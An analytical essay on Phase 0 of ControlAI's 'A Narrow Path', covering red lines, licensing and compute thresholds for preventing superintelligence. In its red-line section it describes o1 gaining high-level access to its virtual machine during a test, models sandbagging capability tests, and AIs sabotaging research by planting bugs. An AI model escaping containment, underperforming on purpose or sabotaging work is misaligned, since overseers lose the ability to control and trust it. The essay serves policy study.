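# Phase 0 of A Narrow Path: Red Lines, Licensing and Compute Thresholds

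## What is Phase 0, and what is it meant to prevent?

Phase 0 is the first part of *A Narrow Path*, a plan to prevent the development of artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human intelligence across general tasks, for at least 20 years. It contains the measures for countries to adopt at once: prohibitions on certain kinds of AI, a national regulator, and licences for the largest AI projects. The plan comes from ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns for binding limits on the most powerful AI. Andrea Miotti, Dave Kasten and Tolga Bilge (2024) posted *A Narrow Path* on 7 October on the Alignment Forum, a website for research on keeping AI under human control. Miotti, who founded and directs ControlAI, explained the plan at length later that month on the Future of Life Institute Podcast, in an interview with Gus Docker titled *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative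 AI* (2024).

*A Narrow Path* assumes that AI poses a risk of human extinction and proposes a response meant to solve the problem for at least 20 years, through coordination and without any state imposing it on the rest. Its authors wrote that they had found no other plan that tried to deal with the whole problem. The plan has three phases. Phase 0, "Safety", consists of laws, policies and institutions that would stop the development of AI nobody can control. Phase 1, "Stability", adds international institutions to prevent rivalry between states or a rogue developer from bringing the restrictions down. Phase 2, "Flourishing", uses the time gained to build a science of intelligence and then powerful AI that stays under human control.

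The case for Phase 0 depends heavily on its assumption about extinction risk. Someone who puts that risk close to zero has no reason to accept measures this severe, and the measures themselves would not change that person's mind.

### Superintelligence, training and FLOP

ControlAI's definition of superintelligence varies. Miotti told the Future of Life Institute Podcast that he meant AI smarter than humans across a general range of tasks, and added that in many cases it could be smarter than all humans combined. *The Direct Institutional Plan*, the ControlAI campaign that grew out of *A Narrow Path*, defines superintelligence as systems "more intelligent than all of humanity combined". A system that outdid a capable professional at every kind of office work would meet the first definition but might still fall far short of the second, so a law based on the first would apply much earlier.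 Neither definition covers a system like AlphaFold, which is superhuman at predicting protein structures but does nothing else.

Most current AI systems are neural networks, very large collections of numbers ("weights") that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. During training, a computer runs the network on examples, measures how far its outputs are from the desired ones, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this an enormous number of times. Engineers choose the data, the layout of the network and the training procedure, but they do not write the weights, and they cannot tell by reading billions of them what the finished system will do. Miotti and his co-authors coined the term "found systems" for AI of this kind because developers find it by mathematical optimisation.

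All of this is arithmetic, so the size of a training run can be measured by counting operations. One FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single calculation such as multiplying two numbers. FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures the speed of a chip or data centre. Multiplying FLOP/s by running time in seconds gives total FLOP. An earlier proposal, *Taking control* (2023), would have capped training worldwide at 10²⁴ FLOP, "around the size of ChatGPT". A chip that performed 10¹⁵ operations per second would take 10⁹ seconds, about 32 years, to reach that cap. A thousand such chips working together at full speed would take less than 12 days.

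A developer who wants to train a large system in a reasonable time needs many chips, which an inspector can count. Miotti pointed out that chips are physical, bulky and expensive, and that only a thin supply chain produces them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sets its limits in numbers of operations for a similar reason, since operations, unlike intelligence, are relatively easy to define and measure.

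### Why prevention comes before control

The lack of any measure of intelligence is central to A Narrow Path's case for preventing superintelligence first and working out how to control it afterwards. Miotti compares intelligence to temperature. People could always tell hot from cold, but they could not make precise predictions about heat until somebody built scales to measure it. AI developers do have scaling laws, which describe how systems become more capable as more computing power is used to train them, and Miotti grants that these help. But developers cannot use them to predict the size at which a model will write code or persuade people as well as a person does. He said developers may still be discovering new abilities a year after they tested and released a model. If he is right, developers would learn what a superintelligence can do only once it exists.

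Existing methods of control do not reassure Miotti either. He and Docker discussed reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and further training strengthens the kind they prefer. Miotti likened it to training an animal you do not understand with candy and a stick. Behaviour improves in the situations the trainers check, but they learn little about what goes on inside the system or how it will act in unfamiliar ones. Docker objected that ChatGPT seemed helpful and well aligned to him. Miotti said he was mostly happy with its answers too, but was concerned about agents, AI systems that act on their own in the world with access to the internet and other tools. He added that a company that found a reliable method of control would have no way to make its competitors use it, especially those in other countries.

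Being unable to predict a technology's effects supports a prohibition only if people could not recover from the first serious mistake. People accept uncertainty about the effects of many things, such as new medicines, because they can withdraw a product that turns out badly. Miotti believes that recovery would be impossible with superintelligence, and that a world in which anybody may build it ends in human extinction, though he acknowledged that others are sceptical. Most of the disagreement about Phase 0 is over this premise, which *A Narrow Path* assumes.

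Docker raised the opposite worry with Miotti, that institutions able to stop everyone on earth from building something would hold a degree of authoritarian control many people could not accept. Miotti replied that states already forbid private citizens to build nuclear or biological weapons, and that few people regard this as tyranny. He conceded a trade-off between speed and safety, but argued that a state that lets dangerous AI spread will later need far more intrusive surveillance to contain it. The nuclear comparison is loose, because the chips a regulator would watch also do a vast amount of ordinary commercial work. But the prohibition he wants is narrower than a halt to AI. He expects AI short of superintelligence to automate most labour and transform education within the same 20 years.

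Miotti called the 20-year figure a "forcing function" because it makes the authors imagine every measure in force and ask whether they would expect superintelligence to remain unbuilt for that long. He compared this to working through a mathematical proof, rather than having a general feeling that a policy helps on the margin. The length also reflects how slowly governments build institutions and how often planners underestimate the time needed. It is also longer than the authors' own forecast, which put superintelligence three to 15 years away. The lower figure drew on a recent estimate by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and the upper one allowed for a slowdown in the gains from larger training runs.

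Nobody can estimate how long the science of control will take, and none of this is an attempt to. If it took 40 years, then by the reasoning behind Phase 0, the prohibitions would have to last that long.

### The early criticism of the plan's sources

One of the first readers to comment on *A Narrow Path* checked the factual claims in its introduction against their footnotes and judged about half of them adequately supported. The introduction states that recent history shows people can create AI that rivals humanity. The footnote cited a March 2023 *Scientific American* article whose author gave ChatGPT an IQ test and scored it at 155. The commenter thought the claim was probably true but not defensible from that source. The introduction also based a claim about cost on "reasonable" estimates without naming one.

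The commenter was more satisfied with the evidence that leading figures acknowledge a risk of extinction. The footnotes cited two well-known open letters, a statement by Altman, and speeches by Rishi Sunak, then British prime minister, and Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission. They also cited the Gladstone report as a sign that the US government recognises the risk, but the commenter thought the report was far from establishing this.

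A second commenter was harsher about a claim that the first had let pass, that companies say superintelligence is a matter of "when" and not "if". The objection seems right. Both sources for the claim used phrases like "I expect" and "could arrive", which don't express certainty. One of them was a personal essay by Avital Balwit, chief of staff to the head of the AI company Anthropic, with a note that it did not reflect the company's views.

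The first commenter called such looseness standard in advocacy, and another reader replied that a missing reference does not make a claim false. The faults are in the introduction, which argues that the danger is near and widely admitted. These faults do not settle whether the measures would work if the danger is real.

### How the parts fit together

*A Narrow Path* separates conditions from policies. A condition names something that must not exist if people are to stay safe, and a policy is the law or institution that enforces it. ControlAI's *Designing the DIP* explains why ControlAI insists on policies, arguing that "detection without enforcement is insufficient." It criticises organisations that test AI for dangerous behaviour because their plans end with a report, which a company can read and ignore.

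In 2025 ControlAI condensed the measures into a two-page brief for governments, ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*. The brief is a later restatement, so its wording and details belong to 2025 and not to the original plan. It lists four prohibitions:

- **No superintelligent AIs.** No system may surpass human intelligence in general tasks.
- **No unbounded AIs.** Nobody may develop or deploy a system without a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that it will not use the capabilities of concern.
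- **No environmental breakout.** No system may be able to escape the computing environment that its developers have assigned to it.
- **No AIs improving AIs.** AI systems may not improve or develop other AI systems, particularly those that no human wrote directly.

Only the first of these prohibits superintelligence itself, and the other three protect that prohibition. Miotti reasoned that any limit on an AI system is useless if the system can improve itself past the limit or leave the place where the limit applies. A safety case serves a related purpose, because regulators who do not know what a system can do cannot rely on any other assumption about it.

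In addition to the prohibitions, the brief proposes a regulator and a licensing system, with separate licences for training, large computing facilities and applications. The regulator would develop from the AI safety institutes that several governments have set up. ControlAI's UK brief gives this role to the AI Security Institute.

Prohibitions and licences apply to different projects. Suppose a small team trains a model on modest hardware, and the model turns out to be able to escape its server. The team needs no training licence because its run was too small, but it has crossed a red line, a prohibition that applies whatever the size of the system and whoever builds it. A large company that trains an enormous model with no sign of a forbidden ability has crossed no red line, but it needs a licence, and the regulator can examine its plans before, during and after the work. The regulator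 uses compute thresholds, amounts of computing power above which a legal duty begins, to identify which projects to examine. Being above or below a threshold does not show whether a system is safe.

Miotti acknowledged this last limitation. He said that computing power is the best available proxy for ability, but that better algorithms can produce a stronger system from the same number of operations. He wanted "defense in depth" so that policy would not rest on thresholds alone. *The Closing Window* (2026) considers a stricter regime, in which states would prohibit training above a threshold and also restrict research that makes the threshold less effective, including research that raises the general capabilities of AI. Phase 0's prohibition on AIs improving AIs is narrower. It is aimed at research done by machines, and Miotti said that he wanted to leave humans free to improve AI. Human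 researchers could therefore continue to make the thresholds less effective, and one forum commenter named uncontrolled progress in algorithms as the plan's primary weakness.

*A Narrow Path* nonetheless expects Phase 0, if carried out correctly, to keep *anyone* from developing superintelligence for 20 years. National laws cannot do that unless every country able to build it passes them. Phase 0 does include a treaty, which the national briefs leave out. Gideon Daniel Giftson T reviewed the plan's policies, six by his count, in a June 2025 policy hackathon entry preserved in Longterm Wiki's *Red Teaming A Narrow Path*. He found that states had too little incentive to sign, and he would not guarantee the 20 years even with his own amendments. He also found the definitions vague and the policies on AI capabilities technically unsound. Vagueness does the most harm to the red lines, because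 they apply to systems of every size and so depend entirely on their wording, whereas a licensing rule can fall back on a number.

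## What would the red lines forbid?

ControlAI states each red line in one sentence, so a regulator would have to work out most of what each one means in practice. Under ControlAI's general brief, the regulator could revoke the licences of a developer that crossed a line, delete its AI systems and pursue it criminally. The UK version of the brief omits these penalties.

### Superintelligence

Both ControlAI briefs state the ban on superintelligence as a rule that AI systems "must not surpass human intelligence in general tasks". To find a breach, a regulator would have to decide whose intelligence counts (an average adult's, the best expert's or everyone's together), which tasks are general, and on how many of them a system must outperform people. Miotti himself thinks nobody has a way to measure intelligence, so the regulator would need to use a set of tests instead. The briefs mention "general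 intelligence benchmarks" but name none, and the regulator could run such tests only on a finished system.

Katalina Hernandez (2025) raised lawyers' standard complaint about bans of this type in *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome*. She criticised proposals to ban artificial general intelligence (AGI) that define it as whatever could lead to human extinction. If only the outcome defines the offence, she argued, nobody can apply the law until the outcome has occurred, and extinction leaves no one to enforce it. ControlAI's wording avoids the extreme form of this problem, because an inspector might find a superintelligent system in a laboratory before it did any harm. But if Miotti is right that people could not recover from building one, the inspection would probably come too late.

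TsviBT asked in *What could a policy banning AGI look like* whether fuzzy definitions are really a problem, since the law uses them all the time. Hernandez answered that society can absorb a court's mistake about whether a death was murder or manslaughter, and that the threat of prison keeps most people well away from the line. She expects a ban on AGI to carry fines, as the EU's AI Act does. Companies would then treat the ban as multinationals treat tax law, obeying its letter while achieving perhaps 80% of what it was meant to prevent. The criminal penalties in ControlAI's general brief would help with this, but the definition would still be vague, and a prosecutor will find it hard to convict anyone under it.

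Her remedy is to ban precursors and define them precisely. Nuclear agreements set limits that inspectors can measure, such as 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of highly enriched uranium, or a missile that carries 500 kg for 300 km. Similarly, European data protection law lets a regulator fine a company for poor security before anyone steals data.

This is also ControlAI's best available reply. The other three red lines cover things that would probably come before superintelligence, so a regulator could find a breach while the system was still weak enough to delete. ControlAI's 2026 UK bill goes further in this direction with its category of "ASI precursors". But the reply depends on how well the precursors are defined, and none of the three red lines has a measurable threshold like the 8 kg of plutonium.

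### AI that improves other AI

Miotti fears that each AI system will build a better one faster than people can follow. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls a related scenario plausible, in which AI that automates research and development brings a phase of accelerating growth.

The wording of this rule has changed since 2024. Miotti explained the original policy as a ban on found systems improving other found systems. In the 2025 briefs, the rule covers all AI systems, "particularly those not directly written by humans", so it still emphasizes found systems but is no longer limited to them. Elsewhere in the same briefs, ControlAI describes the forbidden capability as "autonomous self-improvement", which would not cover an engineer who asks a model for code.

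The original policy does not forbid gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights during training. Every step improves an AI system, but people wrote the procedure, so it is not a found system. If it counted as AI, the rule would end machine learning.

A compiler turns an engineer's code into instructions for a chip, and a good one can make a training run much faster. The rule against AIs improving AIs allows this if people wrote the compiler. It forbids engineers from letting a neural network choose the compiler's optimisations, because a found system, one produced by training rather than written by hand, would then be speeding up the production of another. By that logic the rule should also cover AI that designs chips, but Miotti told the Future of Life Institute Podcast that it does not.

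A model that writes part of a training script is a harder case. Docker asked Miotti about an OpenAI researcher who uses code generated by a language model to improve the company's systems. Miotti replied that this lies on a spectrum. He wants to stop GPT-4 from helping "considerably" to develop GPT-5, has no objection to an AI tool that transcribes a meeting about AI development, and would leave the edge cases to the courts. A regulator would need to know both how much of the script the model wrote and how much that part mattered, because ten lines that change how the network learns can matter more than a thousand that record its progress.

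When one model generates training data for another, a found system shapes another's weights quite directly. This looks like a breach even if people choose the data and start the run. But the same reading would also forbid safety work. In the usual form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a second network on people's ratings and use it to score the first network's answers, since people cannot rate millions of them. Google DeepMind also intends to use AI to help oversee sufficiently powerful AI, and the rule would forbid that too if the oversight feeds back into training.

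The rule exists to forbid agents that run research alone, choosing the experiments, writing the code and keeping the best model. Every version of the wording covers this case, and a regulator with access to the company's logs could prove that it had happened.

A red line that forbade only AI improvement involving no person would have loopholes. *Dangers of Closed-Loop AI*, a forum post, proposes roughly this line and lists problems with it, including that a developer can join two systems that each need a person into one that does not. A company could also have one model propose experiments, another write the code and a third judge the results, while an employee approves each step without reading it.

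#### Too onerous or too weak?

One of the plan's first critics on the forum thought the rule wasn't worth including because it addressed few dangers that the other conditions missed, and would be either too unpopular to implement or too weak to be useful. The authors replied that the rule covers only found systems, a very small subset of all AI activity, and doesn't affect most innocuous software. Another reader then asked whether the definition would in fact cover nearly every useful AI system, including ChatGPT, since optimisation finds their weights.

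That reader was right about the definition, but the rule forbids only one use of a found system. Anyone could still ask ChatGPT to draft a contract. How much the rule would disrupt therefore depends on how much AI developers rely on AI in their own work, which has changed greatly since 2024.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Campbell (2026) put "leads" in quotation marks in the title *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, and some caution is fair because Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind the figure. There is little doubt about the upward trend, however. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*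 describes an internal test of whether Claude could pick a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real projects. Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026.

Anthropic writes that AI systems are "increasingly being used to build the next version of themselves". This is almost exactly what Miotti wanted to prevent in his example of GPT-4 and GPT-5. A strict version of the rule would therefore outlaw how a leading company now works, while a version limited to "autonomous" improvement might permit all of it, because people supervise the work.

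We can put a rough bound on how much the strict version would slow research. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic reported in August that AI made its research significantly faster, though it did not believe the work was going twice as fast. If so, Anthropic would have kept more than half its speed without AI assistance. No company in a race would accept that slowdown alone, but it might if the rule also bound its competitors.

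As a middle position, a regulator could cap the share of research that AI leads. Anthropic's measure shows that a company can at least try to estimate that share, though an outsider would have to check the estimate. There is no agreement on where to set the cap. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* starts from the lack of consensus on which signals should trigger closer monitoring or a pause. Some researchers who share Miotti's worry would oppose him here. Weston and Foerster (2025), writing from Meta, call self-improvement "fraught with danger" in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* and propose that people and AI do AI research together, from first ideas to experiments. They think this would be safer, but it would plainly involve AI helping considerably with the next AI.

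#### Would an AI want to improve itself?

Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argued that the danger of AI self-improvement is smaller than most accounts assume. An AI about to build a more capable successor faces the same risk that people face when they build AI, because the successor may have different goals and treat its maker as an obstacle. Giving the successor the same training objective does not help, because systems often learn goals that were only correlated with reward during training. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests in a world where keys were scarce. When they moved it to a world with more keys than chests, it kept collecting keys it could not use.

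Salib argues that whether a system holds back depends on the order in which it acquires three abilities: seeing the risk, improving AI, and aligning a successor with its own goals. He thinks seeing the risk is the easiest and alignment the hardest. He therefore expects that a system would most likely see the risk before it could build a successor, and would wait until it had solved alignment. He predicts that progress would level off at about human ability, at least if the decision were up to the AIs.

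AIs that are reluctant to improve themselves may be improved anyway. Salib accepts that people could push AI past human level themselves, and that they could build narrow tools with no awareness of any goals and use them to improve AI, which he calls a serious danger. Research at Anthropic is broadly this kind of directed improvement, since the company sets the aims and supervises the work. The jump from under 1% to 26% in six months shows that improvement can be fast without any AI having chosen it, though it doesn't refute Salib, whose argument concerns systems free to choose. A reluctant model would have to refuse the work or sabotage it. Salib suggests that AIs might hold progress back by corrupting researchers' data and planting bugs in their code, which a regulator could hardly count as a safeguard.

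### AI that escapes its environment

An AI system's environment is the computer, or the sealed-off part of one, where its developer runs it. ControlAI says in its general brief that AI systems must not "be able to escape" their designated environments, and in its UK brief that they "must not escape" them.

The general wording bans a capability, which a regulator can look for before anything goes wrong. Testers put the model in a sealed environment, instruct or tempt it to get out, and see whether it does. A single escape shows that the model has the capability. Even a hundred failed attempts are much weaker evidence that it doesn't, because the testers may have missed a method or the model may have underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The reviewer of Giftson T's hackathon entry, preserved by Longterm Wiki, singled out sandbagging as a potential problem for the plan.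 The result also depends on how secure the test environment is. A model may escape a carelessly configured server but not a well-secured one, so a strict regulator could end up banning every model with serious hacking skills.

The UK wording bans conduct, so the regulator must show that an escape took place, for example from network records or a copy of the model on someone else's machine. This is fairer to a developer that has strong containment for a capable model. But the regulator can only prove an escape after it happens, when the system may have spread too far for anyone to delete it, and Hernandez's objection to bans defined by outcome then applies in full. Given the plan's purpose, the general brief's wording is better.

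The general brief and the UK brief could lead to different judgments about an incident from September 2024. OpenAI was testing its o1 model on a computer security puzzle, and the puzzle was broken. By Miotti's account, o1 gained high-level access to the virtual machine it was running on, started a new environment and solved the puzzle there. It crossed one boundary but never left the server. Under the general brief, this is evidence of a forbidden ability. Under the UK brief, whether it counts as an escape depends on where the designated environment ended. If the developer chooses that boundary, it could draw it around the whole server and report no escape.

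Miotti wanted outside inspectors to decide such questions. He also suggested that a company that finds this ability in a model must remove or constrain it, and must give up the model if it can do neither. Allowing companies to constrain the ability brings his proposal somewhat closer to the UK wording, since a constrained model may still have the skill.

In addition to prohibiting escape, both briefs would let the regulator forbid a system's access to outside networks, "even with authorisation", if it considered the extent of the access unsafe by design. This could cover many ordinary products, such as an assistant whose owner has given it an email account and a credit card.

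### Unbounded AI

The ban on unbounded AI puts the burden of proof on the developer, whereas under the other red lines the regulator has to show that a system did or could do something forbidden. Miotti took the idea from engineering, where builders calculate how many cars a bridge will bear before anyone drives over it. Some AI developers can do something similar. The developers of a network trained only on medical scans to detect cancer can be sure it will not hack a bank, and Miotti thinks the developers of AlphaFold could be nearly as confident.

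The developer meets the burden of proof with a safety case, which is an argument that the system is safe in the setting the case describes. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposes borrowing this tool from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The reviewer presumes that the system is unsafe until a convincing argument shows otherwise, so a regulator doesn't have to prove any danger, only find that the case is missing or fails.

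ControlAI's briefs also differ on this point, perhaps by accident. The general brief would forbid systems for which "there are no safety cases", so a developer without a written safety case would be in breach. The UK brief would forbid systems for which a robust case "cannot be made". Under that wording, a developer without a safety case could argue that one could still be written, and the regulator would have to show that it couldn't.

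Buhl and colleagues sketched a safety case for a large general model. It aims to show that the chance of the system causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths is less than one in ten million per year, because the system could not do such harm even if it tried. The developer breaks this claim down by specific dangerous ability, tests for each one, and leaves a margin for a year of expected improvements in how people prompt the model and connect it to tools. Buhl and colleagues did not claim that such a case would be sound, and it is hard to see how any set of tests could support a probability that small.

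An argument from inability also gets weaker as models improve. Anthropic could hardly argue now that Claude is unable to help improve AI. It would have to show instead that its safeguards hold, or that Claude will not misuse its abilities. Buhl and colleagues wrote in 2024 that nobody yet knew how to give reliable assurance of this for systems with much more dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's own statements in 2026 suggest this is still true. Benzinga reported that the company's August risk report acknowledged growing uncertainty about the risks from autonomous AI. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* quotes the company as saying that whether anyone can solve alignment for AI that fully improves itself is "something we are least certain about". These doubts do not prove that a safety case is impossible, but a regulator that presumes danger would not need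 such proof.

ControlAI also wants a safety case before anyone develops a system, but the evidence in the sketch comes from tests on a finished one. Miotti thinks developers could in principle bound what a general model can do, by learning to read its inner workings or by showing, say, that it had seen no chemistry during training. He said in 2024 that nobody had done this. Developers could not make the chemistry argument for a model trained on a large part of the internet.

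If nobody can make the case, the rule works as a moratorium on general models, including many far short of superintelligence. Giftson T openly proposed such a moratorium, to last until the tools for analysing general AI catch up. ControlAI does not present its rule this way. A moratorium would also be hard to reconcile with Miotti's expectation that AI will automate most labour during the same 20 years, unless narrow systems can do that work.

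The regulator could avoid this result by accepting weaker safety cases. But critics in other industries say safety cases give false assurance because good ones are very difficult to write and review, and Buhl and colleagues found little empirical evidence on whether they work. Both briefs ask for a "robust" argument without defining the word. The regulator would halt nearly all work on general AI if it set the standard as high as the plan's assumptions imply, but very little if it accepted the 2024 sketch.

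## How would the licences and compute thresholds work, and would they hold?

A regulator could not check every AI system in a country for breaches of the red lines. To narrow the search, ControlAI would require companies to get a licence before carrying out a very large training run, operating a powerful data centre or building a product on a licensed model.

### The regulator

The AI safety institutes study advanced AI and advise governments, but they cannot order a company to stop. ControlAI would give them that power by law. A board would set the thresholds, decide which capabilities require a licence and, if necessary, order the shutdown of a model or application. A Scientific Advisory Group would keep the board informed about new capabilities and risks. None of the briefs explains how a company could appeal against a shutdown.

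The national versions put the regulator in different places. In the UK brief, ControlAI describes it as independent but places it under the government's science and technology department. In the US brief, ControlAI prefers a separate agency outside the Department of Commerce, led by commissioners whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms. Neither party could hold more than half the seats plus one. ControlAI advises against putting the agency in the Defense Department or the intelligence services, because legal limits on their dealings with Americans would make it hard to work with American companies.

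Fees from the companies it regulates could fund the US agency, much as drug companies help fund the Food and Drug Administration. ControlAI thinks fees would encourage prompt decisions. Fees could also make the agency reluctant to stop large projects, since that would reduce its income.

### Three licences

Suppose a company wants to train a general model on 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 100 days. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, so at full speed the run would use 8.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Anything above 10²⁵ FLOP requires a **training licence**, so the company must submit a detailed plan for reducing the risks, including a way to shut the system down if they become unacceptable. In the general and UK briefs, the plan must match the voluntary commitments that AI companies made at the 2024 summit in Seoul, which the licence would make compulsory. ControlAI doesn't say how good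 a plan must be to pass.

The data centre needs a **compute licence** because its chips together exceed 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Its operator must track the hardware and check its customers' identities, as banks do. A cloud provider that rents out chips has the same duties.

Later, a software firm wants to use the finished model to schedule hospital appointments. It needs an **application licence**, which the regulator grants automatically if the product adds no significant capability. A firm that modified the model so that it could run laboratory experiments on its own would probably have to wait for the regulator to decide. Under the US brief, both firms would also have to declare their product's purpose and sector, and get any approval that the sector's rules require. ControlAI wants to stop companies from building a dangerous general model and seeking approval for only one narrow use.

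The application licence would affect far more firms than the other two, since many products run on a few large models. Automatic approval would keep the burden on these firms small, but it would also leave the regulator with little information beyond what they choose to declare.

A company with an acceptable plan could train a model at 10²⁷ FLOP or more as long as it crossed no red line. The briefs give no size at which the regulator must refuse.

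### What the figures would catch

A data centre reaches 10¹⁷ FLOP/s with about 100 H100s, or fewer of Nvidia's newer, faster chips. At that speed, it would need 10⁸ seconds, about 3.2 years of uninterrupted full use, to perform 10²⁵ operations. A site ten times faster would need 116 days. Real training runs take longer because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. So a developer who wants to reach the training threshold within a year or two has to use hardware whose operator already holds a licence and knows who the customer is.

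Most universities and small firms would not need a training licence. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, estimates that a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP costs around a million dollars, so 10²⁵ FLOP would cost about ten million at the same price per operation. But some capable models, including DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, would not have needed a licence either. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* puts them at about 4 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP respectively, and describes both as near the frontier.

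### Better algorithms

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. If the number needed falls threefold a year, a model that takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train today will take 10²⁵ ÷ 3⁵, or about 4 × 10²², in five years. A site just below the compute threshold could perform that many operations in five days, so a project that needs both licences today would then need neither.

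The threefold rate comes from research published in 2024, and MIRI says newer data suggest a much faster one. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, found a lower rate. They took the best publicly known training recipe and the best public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained small models on combinations of the two, and compared the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data had cut the computing power needed by a factor of 12, and better models by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they amount to about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year. At that rate, a training run that needs 10²⁵ FLOP today would need about 4 × 10²³ in five years, and the same unlicensed site could complete it in seven weeks.

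These rates may not hold for runs of other sizes. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many innovations help large runs much more than small ones. In his invented example, a new design makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ FLOP but four times as efficient at 10²⁵. Patel and Han's largest runs used only 10¹⁹ FLOP, so their results would leave out much of the benefit of such a design. But a developer using it in a run of 10²² FLOP would lose much of the benefit too, so five years of threefold annual progress at the frontier would probably not reduce the compute needed all the way to 4 × 10²² FLOP. Better data may instead help small runs more, since Patel and Han suspect that careful selection matters less for large models, which have capacity to spare.

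Progress may also have sped up in 2026. In November, OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 of its models after pretraining, the first stage of training. Log-perplexity measures how badly a model predicts unseen text, in this case OpenAI's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR, found that it fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Larger training runs also lower log-perplexity, so this is not a sevenfold gain in efficiency. But a METR staff member quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) thinks that efficiency accounts for a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research, and that perplexity is a better basis for limits than computing power alone.

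A less dramatic explanation for the sevenfold figure is that OpenAI was catching up. A forum user, gw (2026), points out in *gw's Shortform* that the company had failed for two years to scale up its pretraining, and that its president described the March 2026 model as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If so, the figure is a poor guide to the next few years. A regulator would still have a problem, because it would have seen steady progress in the published models while the improvements accumulated inside the company.

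AI may now be speeding up these efficiency gains. In August, Anthropic did not believe that AI had doubled the speed of its research. In November, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concluded from a METR investigation of the company that its progress had already reached twice the fastest pace it had sustained before AI contributed much. If the pace of efficiency gains alone doubled, a threefold yearly gain would become ninefold, and matching a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP would take only 4 × 10²² FLOP two and a half years later.

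The rule against AIs improving AIs would help to protect the thresholds. Patel and Han cite the researcher Ryan Greenblatt's observation that many past improvements in data are the kind automated researchers could find by simple trial and error. Keeping AI out of the work would slow such improvements, but people made most of the progress between 2019 and 2025.

### Computing power at run time

A training threshold does not count the operations a model performs once people are using it. Reasoning models work through many intermediate steps before they answer, and often do better when they can take more. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures of capability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three, which it attributed to reasoning models.

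OpenAI has made its models much more capable with little improvement in pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards the model for good results. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A regulator could and should count the compute used for reinforcement learning towards the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, but ControlAI's briefs do not specify whether it would.

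The compute licence covers some of this, because the limit of 10¹⁷ FLOP/s applies to a data centre whether it trains models or runs them. But the operator only has to track its chips and check its customers, and doesn't have to limit how long a model works on a problem.

The application licence looks more useful. A product that gave a licensed model far more running time, along with new tools, might add enough capability to lose its automatic approval. The board would have to decide how much added capability is "significant" and what happens if a firm raises the running time after getting its licence.

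The Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommends another option, a law on frontier AI that covers large developers rather than particular models or uses. American law already takes this approach in finance and insurance, where risky products change quickly. A company could not then escape its duties by moving from pretraining to reinforcement learning. The approach works less well against more efficient algorithms, which may let a small company do what only a large one can do now.

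### Can the regulator keep up?

The board in ControlAI's plan could lower the thresholds as algorithms improve. Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* likewise recommends a mechanism for updating any training threshold. A commenter on *On the Gladstone Report*, a forum post, thinks regulators are very unlikely to lower a threshold once it is set, and would therefore set the initial one well below the level that current algorithms seem to require. The worry is reasonable, since every reduction would impose duties on firms that had none before, giving them a reason to lobby against it. Parliament could write a yearly reduction into the law and require the board to justify skipping one.

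There is also a limit to how low a threshold can usefully go. MIRI chose to start monitoring at 10²² FLOP partly because hobbyists would not cross that threshold by accident. A single H100 would take 116 days to reach it. If the board cut the training threshold threefold every year to keep up with algorithms, the threshold would fall from 10²⁵ to 10²² FLOP in a little over six years. At Patel and Han's slower rate, this would take about 11 years. Phase 0 has to last 20 years, and for the rest of that time the board would have to either license hobbyists or let anyone train the models that need a licence today.

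This would be tolerable if today's licensed models are harmless, because the threshold only has to stay below the amount of compute needed to build a dangerous one. But nobody knows what that amount is, and it can't be calculated from scaling laws, partly because, as MIRI points out, they assume fixed algorithms and data.

The red lines would still cover a small but dangerous project, though the regulator would have a harder time finding it because its developer would not have applied for a licence.

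A better argument for thresholds is that inspectors can count chips. In Keep the Future Human, the physicist Anthony Aguirre contrasts hardware with software, which costs almost nothing to copy and easily crosses borders. A developer can also estimate how much compute a training run will use before it starts, but can't test the model's capabilities that early. Some developers would still try to hide their work, and MIRI names large covert chip clusters as a problem for its own scheme.

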